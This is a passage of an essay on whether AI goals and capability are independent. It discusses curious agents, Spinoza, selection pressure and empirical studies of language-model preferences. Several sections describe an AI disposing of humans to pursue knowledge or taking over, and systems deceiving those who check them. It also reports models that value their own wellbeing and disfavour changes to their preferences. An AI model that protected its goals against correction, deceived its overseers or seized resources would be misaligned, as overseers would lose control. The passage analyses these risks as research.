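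As with AIXI's rewards, the designer could just as easily put a minus sign in front of the formula. The agent would then toss the fair coin and avoid the other one, because tossing that one could teach it something. It would probably remain ignorant, so it is one of the exceptions that Armstrong allows to the orthogonality thesis. But its ignorance would come from its goal, not from a fault in how it predicts or plans.

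### Curiosity in video games

Engineers have built much simpler agents of this kind. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them any score or telling them when a game had ended. One part of each agent predicted what would happen after its next action, and the agent got a reward whenever the prediction was wrong, which is a rough version of the reward for surprise.

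The agents learned to play many of the games anyway. In about 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they processed the images, they outscored an agent that pressed buttons at random. One got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When two curious agents played each other at Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that they broke the program running the game.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, which disappear when hit. The curious agent did not seek points, but it learned to break bricks because the pattern of those remaining became more complicated, and so harder to predict. It also learned not to lose, because losing brings back the original wall, which it had seen many times. In other games it likewise avoided dying, because dying took it back to the familiar start.

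Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity led to high scores because people design games so that making progress means seeing new things. The agent could do worse than random button-pressing, as it did in the game Atlantis, when the score had little to do with novelty or the agent explored badly. So the agent's goal matched the goal set for players largely because of how people had designed the games.

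Burda and colleagues also tested the problem of the detuned television. They built a maze of nine rooms, with a reward for reaching the last one. An agent that wanted only this reward never found it, so it learned nothing. An agent that was also curious usually learned to reach the last room every time. Then they put a television in the maze and let the curious agent switch to a random channel. The agent could now surprise itself whenever it liked, and it learned the way to the last room far more slowly. Given enough time, some agents still learned to reach it consistently.

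The television can have this effect even if it isn't truly random. As Burda and colleagues point out, an agent too simple to understand something will keep finding it surprising. A chess match might hold such an agent's attention just as static does. Other researchers have tried rewarding agents for improving their predictions, which is closer to rewarding information, because agents can't get better at predicting static. Random network distillation, a method from later in 2018, instead rewards an agent's errors in predicting the result of a fixed calculation on the current image. That calculation involves no chance, so the errors should fade with enough practice.

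### Would it spare people?

Spinoza thought that a person who wanted above all to understand would be good to others. In his view, the highest good of people who seek virtue is to know God, and everyone can enjoy this equally (4p36). Someone who seeks virtue will also want for others the good he wants for himself (4p37). Spinoza also held that nothing in nature is more useful to a person than another person led by reason, so there is no better use of anyone's skill than helping people live by reason (Appendix 9).

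A knowledge-seeking agent could compete with people for resources, even though knowledge can be shared without running out. It would need energy, materials and room for its instruments, and people need the same things. In the same way, two astronomers who want to point the same telescope at different stars are in competition, even if each would be glad to read the other's results.

The formal agent also lacks the desire described in 4p37. Its reward depends only on what it learns itself, so it gets no reward for teaching a child to read unless it learns something by doing so. Its only reason to help people would be their usefulness to it, as in Appendix 9. That is a good reason among people of roughly equal ability, but a much weaker one for a machine that could build better research assistants than us.

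Spinoza thinks other people are useful to us because they share our nature. He says we know of nothing else in nature whose mind we can enjoy and that we can have as a friend, so our own advantage doesn't require us to preserve other things. In his view, we may keep, destroy or adapt them as suits us (Appendix 26). He doesn't deny that animals feel, but he thinks we may use them as we please because their nature is different from ours (4p37, note).

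A machine that adopted this reasoning could conclude that, although we might have feelings, our nature differs from its own, so it is free to preserve or destroy us. The next paragraph of the Appendix makes this worse, because it counts among the benefits of external things the knowledge we gain by observing them and changing them into different forms (Appendix 27). An agent that wanted only to understand would be particularly interested in that benefit.

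A follower of Spinoza could reply that people agree in nature to the extent that they live by reason (4p35), and that a reasoning machine might share that much with us. This is a fair reading, but sharing reason with the machine would protect only people who live by reason, and Spinoza thinks few people do (Appendix 13). He can still urge us to be patient with the rest because they are human and we are better off living among them, but a machine might not be better off living among them.

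### Because we are interesting

Elon Musk has given a different reason to think that such a machine would spare us. In an interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023, he said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because we are "an interesting part of the universe". When he launched his company xAI that July, he said again that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity, since a universe with people is much more interesting than one without.

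An agent that sought only knowledge would have some reason to keep people alive, because it could learn from us for a long time. A paperclip-maker would have no reason to keep us once we were no use for making paperclips. Killing everyone would also permanently end the knowledge-seeker's chance to find out what people might go on to do or invent, and agents of this kind are built to avoid losing opportunities to learn.

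But Musk compares a planet with people to the same planet without them, while a curious machine would compare keeping us with everything else it could do with the same resources. Suppose it expects to learn 100 units by leaving us alone for a thousand years, and 1,000 units by covering the Earth with telescopes and particle detectors. If it made detailed records of us first, it would also get 60 of the original 100. It would then choose the records and the telescopes, for a total of 1,060. These numbers are invented, but Musk is right only if leaving people in place would teach the machine more than *any* other use of the planet, which seems unlikely.

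The machine could also lose interest in us. The second coin was worth only one toss, and people might become predictable to a mind that had watched billions of them. If the machine were more like a surprise-seeker, it might never get bored, but it could be as interested in static as in people.

Being interested in something also doesn't mean treating it well. The agent that played Breakout was interested in the wall of bricks, and its interest led it to knock the wall down. Biologists who are fascinated by mice breed them in cages and dissect them. A curious machine might keep people alive to find out how they respond to hunger, war or unfamiliar diseases. Musk's argument is therefore at most a reason to expect that some people would survive. Any reason to expect that they would be free or happy would have to come from a goal other than curiosity.

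### Training a machine on the *Ethics*

*Intrinsic Alignment Through Spinozist Metaphysics*, a 2026 proposal on the online forum LessWrong, tries to use Spinoza's philosophy to give an AI more than curiosity. It proposes training a language model on an annotated version of the *Ethics* and making it one part of a larger AI system. This part would have "elevated authority" over the others, like a conscience, and would evaluate the system's actions on a single scale, where more understanding also means more freedom, joy and good.

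Spinoza held that there is only one substance, God or Nature, and that everything else is a "mode", or expression, of it. The hope behind the proposal is that an AI that understood this would see that harming people was incoherent, because it and the people it harmed would be expressions of the same thing. It would become safer as it became more capable. For example, if a man asked for help flooding his ex-girlfriend with harassing messages, the AI would refuse because the messages would make both him and her worse off, and it would try to help him understand his anger.

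The proposal describes its own weaknesses. Training might produce a model that only talked like Spinoza. Spinoza also took a mind to be the idea of a body, and it isn't clear what a language model's body would be. Nobody has yet trained the system, so there are no results. LessWrong's automated screening rejected the post under a rule against work that relies heavily on language models.

In a discussion of *Intrinsic AI Alignment Based on a Rational Foundation*, a shorter version of the proposal, a reader objected that any ethics can be formalised, so the geometric format gives no reason to choose Spinoza's. The proposer agreed, and noted that Spinoza had set out Descartes' philosophy in the same way. The proposer meant the format only as a convenient starting point, because critics could point to the exact step they thought was wrong.

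One such step is from "we are the same substance" to "I shouldn't harm you". Spinoza firmly believed that everything is an expression of one substance, including cattle, rocks and the smallpox virus. He still wrote in the *Ethics* that we may destroy other things when it suits us, and a model that learned the book thoroughly would learn that passage too.

The proposal calls this kind of alignment "intrinsic" because it is supposed to come from the AI's understanding of what it is, not from imposed rules. But people would choose the book, write the scale of values, and give the Spinozist part authority over the rest of the system. If another team trained the same part on a manual for making paperclips and gave it the same authority, the system would presumably defer to the manual instead.

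## Do goals and capability vary independently in real systems?

Replacing the *Ethics* with a paperclip manual would work only if a team could change a capable system's goal without damaging whatever makes it capable. Bostrom's thesis doesn't guarantee that a team could do this, because it is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from his claim to a much stronger one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. Several writers accept Bostrom's claim but reject the stronger one, because they think that whatever makes real minds capable also affects what those minds want.

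### Does competition favour some goals?

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous blogger lumpenspace (2026) concedes that a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But lumpenspace argues that when agents compete with one another and improve themselves, those that want to become more intelligent, keep their options open and understand the world better should tend to beat those that want something else. If minds converge on any goal, lumpenspace expects it to be intelligence itself, an idea that comes from the philosopher Nick Land.

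*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a simpler argument of this kind, that an AI spending nothing on useless paperclips would eventually displace AIs that made them. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a hundredth of its gains on paperclips and grows by 9.9%. After 1,000 years the paperclip maker has about 40% of its rival's resources, and after 5,000 years about 1%.

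But a patient clip-maker would reinvest everything, including that hundredth, while it had rivals, and make its paperclips afterwards. lumpenspace grants this, but thinks that wanting paperclips has other disadvantages. "Paperclip" is a human-scale idea, so an AI whose understanding of physics kept improving would have to keep working out what counted as one. It would also have to go on caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of its training, and turn down changes to itself that would make it more competitive.

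These disadvantages look small for an agent that is postponing its goal anyway. It can follow the rule "get stronger now, make paperclips later" and put off defining a paperclip until then. Selection acts on what agents do, so it can neither remove nor protect a goal that isn't yet affecting their behavior. If the contest never ended, copying errors might gradually garble the goal, but a clever agent that wanted paperclips would foresee this and have good reason to check its copies.

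The contest might also end if one AI got so far ahead that it had no rivals left, a possibility lumpenspace calls the real crux. In the post, lumpenspace replies that such an AI would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for new threats. That seems right, but even a permanent need for intelligence would give the AI a reason to use it, not to want it for its own sake.

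Competition may not favour intelligence. A reader of the post pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever. If AIs could copy themselves quickly with almost no resources, huge numbers of simple ones might beat a few brilliant ones. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

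For now, people do most of the selecting. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that users keep the AI systems that are useful to them, which favours submissive systems over power-hungry ones. A comment on *Orthogonality is Expensive*, another forum post, similarly suggests that if AI developed slowly and people deleted any system that tried to do something misaligned, evolutionary pressure would favour friendliness. As the comment notes, this would work only if the systems didn't deceive the people checking them. So selection can tie goals to capability, but which goals it favours depends on who or what is selecting.

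The main evidence in lumpenspace's post comes from human history. Evolution gave us drives for food, sex and status, and we went on to develop category theory and build particle colliders, so goals seem to broaden as intelligence grows. But we still have those drives, and few people want intelligence above everything else. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the evolution of human abilities is a bad analogy for AI training. Each generation of animals performs billions of steps of learning, and what it learned is lost when it dies. Natural selection only slightly changes the traits of the next generation, whereas developers keep the network that has done the learning.

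Unlike most writers on this subject, lumpenspace lists results that would count against the view. They include capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. They also include agents with narrow goals routinely beating agents that pursue intelligence.

### Do values change when beliefs do?

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) takes a position between Bostrom's critics and his defenders. Taylor rejects what she calls diagonality, the claim that all final goals converge as intelligence increases. She also rejects the strong form of orthogonality in Arbital, according to which even a strange goal brings no extra difficulty. In her view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without giving every agent the same ones.

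Taylor's most persuasive argument concerns an agent's ontology, meaning its account of what exists. Suppose a man wants, for its own sake, to keep the spirit of a river happy, and then learns that rivers have no spirits. He might protect the river, help the people who live beside it, or give up. His discovery upsets his final goal but doesn't determine what should replace it. Taylor doubts that any method can satisfactorily carry an old goal over into a new ontology. Relativity, for example, doesn't simply add detail to Newton's physics, so a translation from one to the other has to distort something.

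A clip-maker would have an easier time than the man by the river, because it could learn from better physics what paperclips are made of without getting any reason to think there are none. It might have to decide whether a loop of wire a few atoms thick counts, and two clip-makers might decide differently, but neither would switch to curing diseases. Taylor thinks paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and would become a less natural thing to care about above that level. That would make the goal more awkward to specify, which is a problem for the strong form of the thesis, but she accepts that something like a clip-maker seems possible.

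She also argues from consistency. Nobody can calculate expected utilities exactly in a complicated world, so simple minds have rough and inconsistent preferences. Inconsistent preferences can leave an agent worse off. Somebody who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pence poorer. We should therefore expect more intelligent agents to have more consistent preferences, a prediction that researchers can test. This would connect intelligence with the *form* of an agent's goals but not with their content, since the curer and the clip-maker are equally consistent.

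A further argument is that the line between beliefs and values is partly arbitrary. Taylor shows that we can double the weight an agent gives to some possibility, halve the value of everything that happens in it, and leave all its choices the same. Take two people deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of having an umbrella in the rain | 6 | 3 |
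| Value of having an umbrella when it's dry | 4 | 4 |
| Value of having no umbrella in the rain | 0 | 0 |
| Value of having no umbrella when it's dry | 8 | 8 |
| **Score for taking the umbrella** | 5 | 3⅓ |
| **Score for leaving it** | 4 | 2⅔ |

Each of the second person's scores is two thirds of the first person's, so they make the same choice. Someone who saw only their choices couldn't tell whether they differed in their beliefs or their values. Taylor reasons that if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, and intelligence affects beliefs, then intelligence probably affects values too.

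She considers this weaker than the argument from consistency, and it has a fairly good reply. We could record the weather. If it rained on half of such days, the first person's forecasts would be accurate and the second person's wouldn't, which would give us a reason to treat the forecasts as beliefs and the rest as values. The reply doesn't help with claims that nobody can check.

Claims of that kind matter in her next argument, which uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by having programs bet against one another. A theorem-prover settles the bets as it finds proofs. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the algorithm may converge on almost any probability for them. These probabilities are like values in that further reasoning doesn't force a particular answer. But reasoning still changes them by making them fit better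 with the algorithm's other probabilities, and a fixed utility function wouldn't change in that way. Taylor takes this as a sign that realistic minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed.

Logical induction is a model of belief, however, and a designer could attach an unchanging utility function to it. Taylor expects such simple designs to fail in powerful systems. A system that searches through enormous numbers of programs might find one with its own aims, and that program could then take over. One reader replied that designers could build in a defence against such programs. We can't say who is right until somebody builds a system like this.

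No one knows how far values depend on intelligence. On a scale where 0 degrees means they move together completely and 90 degrees means they are independent, Taylor's very rough intuition is 3 degrees, though she says she isn't sure what question she is answering. The same reader guessed 60 degrees.

### Does thinking require values?

Heylighen argues that intelligence would be useless without values to direct it. In his example, a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible sequences of moves, too many for any computer to examine. The real world is far more complicated than chess, so a mind has to ignore nearly everything, and it uses its values to choose what to attend to. When an animal tastes a bitter berry, the taste is both a warning and a prediction of illness, so the animal doesn't build a neutral model of the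 berry and then evaluate it.

He infers that an AI with a single goal, such as making paperclips, could never get very far. It would have to consider everything that might get in its way, including hurricanes, rust, termites and sunspots, and every way of dealing with each.

Chess is an unfortunate example for Heylighen, because chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible sequence of moves. They estimate how promising each position is and explore the best ones. Those estimates are values in Heylighen's sense, but they serve the goal of winning, and somebody could train a similar program to lose as quickly as possible. He may be right that a paperclip maker would need many rules of thumb about what matters, but it doesn't follow that they would have to be human ones or that they would replace making paperclips as its final goal.

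Heylighen has a better case with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These learn by predicting how human-written text continues, so they pick up knowledge and values from the same sentences. A model that has to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "wrong". Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. He also thinks there is zero chance of one suggesting human flesh as a raw material for paperclips.

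Learning from human text makes some goals more likely than others, but it doesn't rule out the others. People also write about murderers and fraudsters, and language models can imitate them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) cites several studies, including one by Betley and colleagues (2025), as evidence that some kinds of training and use can shift models towards misaligned behaviour.

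Heylighen also says that language models have no goals of their own and take them from their users. If so, one model can use the same abilities for very different ends, which looks like a limited kind of orthogonality. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes experiments that gave 23 models goals chosen at random from a list of eight. These goals' effects were more similar within a family of models than between families, but the researchers found the results otherwise hard to interpret. At most, this suggests that how a company trains its models affects what they do with a goal they are given.

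### Measuring what models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences and how these change as the models become more capable. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the order of the options can affect a model's choice, they asked about each pair in both orders.

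They converted the choices into utilities with a formula from psychology:

Chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility for the model, σ² measures how much that utility varies from one occasion to another, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about an 84% chance that the model chooses x. A model's preferences are coherent if a single set of utilities predicts most of its choices.

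Mazeika and colleagues measured capability mainly by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The more capable models were more decisive, and their utilities predicted their choices better. They were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a loop that appeared in under 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. They valued a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. Taylor's argument from consistency would lead us to expect these results.

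The models' preferences also became more alike as capability increased. If goals and capability were unrelated in practice, the most capable models should differ from one another about as much as the least capable ones do. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the preferences are similar because the models were trained on much of the same text. Companies also train their best models differently from their weaker ones, often using methods similar to their competitors', so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of the training that produced it.

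Some of the similarity may come from the measurement itself. If two weak models have identical preferences but answer so erratically that half the variation in each one's scores is noise, their scores will have a correlation of only about 0.5. If better models answer less erratically, their scores will correlate more strongly even if their preferences are no more alike.

Capable models don't necessarily have decent preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. Probably no one at OpenAI intended this. If these preferences are real goals, they suggest that ordinary training can give a capable system goals that nobody chose.

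The results offer little support for the view that capability brings a desire for more power. More capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not change with capability. However, these models weren't competing to survive, unlike the agents in lumpenspace's argument, and their developers had trained them to be harmless.

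More capable models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. That resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that current models actively resist being changed.

### Are the preferences really there?

Forcing a model to choose can make it look more decisive than it is. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer that they liked both options equally or that it depended. They gave one of these neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions about their stated preferences. If an indifferent agent has to say "A" or "B" and has a consistent habit for choosing between them, that habit will look like a preference.

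Forced choice has some merit, though, because companies train models to avoid taking sides, so "it depends" may be a trained evasion rather than a sign of indifference. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses forced choices for this reason, and cites evidence that combining many comparisons gives more reliable rankings than asking for ratings directly. It also cites evidence that answers can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options.

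Other studies suggest that one set of utilities may not be enough to describe a model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a model's repeated choices as a mixture of several rankings, and finds that this predicts them better than a single ranking does. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, $10 should make up for swapping the lamp for the clock. The models' answers were too inconsistent for a single utility function to summarise. But the models were judging somebody else's preferences, so their answers are weaker evidence of what the models themselves want.

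Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* more directly. If a model prefers a city cleaning up its river to a new museum opening, it should still prefer the cleanup when it leaves the river clean enough for children to swim in. Ajayi and colleagues used an AI model to write seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and removed any set whose order was doubtful, which left 100 sets. Each model they tested chose between every version and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 series of results per model, each covering one set against one other outcome. A series passed only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

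| Model, from smallest to largest | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, and letting the smallest model reason before answering improved results more than switching to a bigger one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge as models become more capable.

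This is a hard test. A model that ranked the seven versions at random, with no ties, would get the whole order right only once in 5,040 attempts, so even the smallest model's preferences were far from random. Another model, GPT-5.5, helped decide which versions counted as better, so a model could lose marks for disagreeing with GPT-5.5. The table covers three closely related models, while Mazeika and colleagues compared models that differed much more in ability. Coherence might rise a lot between very weak and fairly strong models and then depend mostly on other things, such as how long a model reasons. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that companies may make their smaller models more coherent by training them to imitate larger ones.

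### Do models act on what they prefer?

Even a perfectly coherent ranking might not motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the earlier kind of measurement with seven models, asking about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities they calculated predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, so by this standard the preferences were very coherent.

They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other models compared the entries without knowing which version each came from. If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have written better when winning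 would fund one they had ranked highly.

Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt, to check that a prompt could get the models to do better.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first produced the better work |
|---|---|---|
| Winning pays for an outcome the model ranked highly | Winning pays for one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Doesn't | 76.8% |
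| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning pays for something harmful | Mentions no outcome | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, and did when the prompt urged them to, but the prospect of getting an outcome they had said they preferred made no detectable difference. This looks a lot like the gap between judging something good and wanting it. Mill also went on ranking outcomes during his crisis, although he found it distressing.

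The models wrote worse when their work would support a harmful cause, even though those causes were as imaginary as the sponsor. This counts against the objection that the models didn't take an imaginary sponsor seriously. More likely, the prompts about harmful causes triggered training that developers use specifically to stop models from helping with harm. A preference that appears only when somebody asks about it isn't reinforced by such training.

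Preferences do affect some behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused. These behaviours are all choices or recommendations. Nobody has found good evidence that a model will work harder to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest, as we'd expect if they were its final goals.

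If the models did work harder, that wouldn't prove they had final goals either. A model might write a better essay when doing so would save lives in Japan because it wanted those lives saved, or because it expected its users to approve. The same conduct can come from different combinations of beliefs and values, as Taylor's example of the umbrella-carriers shows.

A better test of independence would train copies of one capable model towards different goals. Researchers would then have to check that each copy pursued its new goal when that took effort, and that none had become less capable. Mazeika and colleagues did part of this when they retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on US census data. The model became less politically biased, and the change carried over to situations that weren't in the training. This makes it more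 likely that capable models share preferences because of how people train them than because capability requires those preferences. But the retraining changed which outcomes the model chose, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that a model can consistently choose an outcome without making any effort to bring it about.
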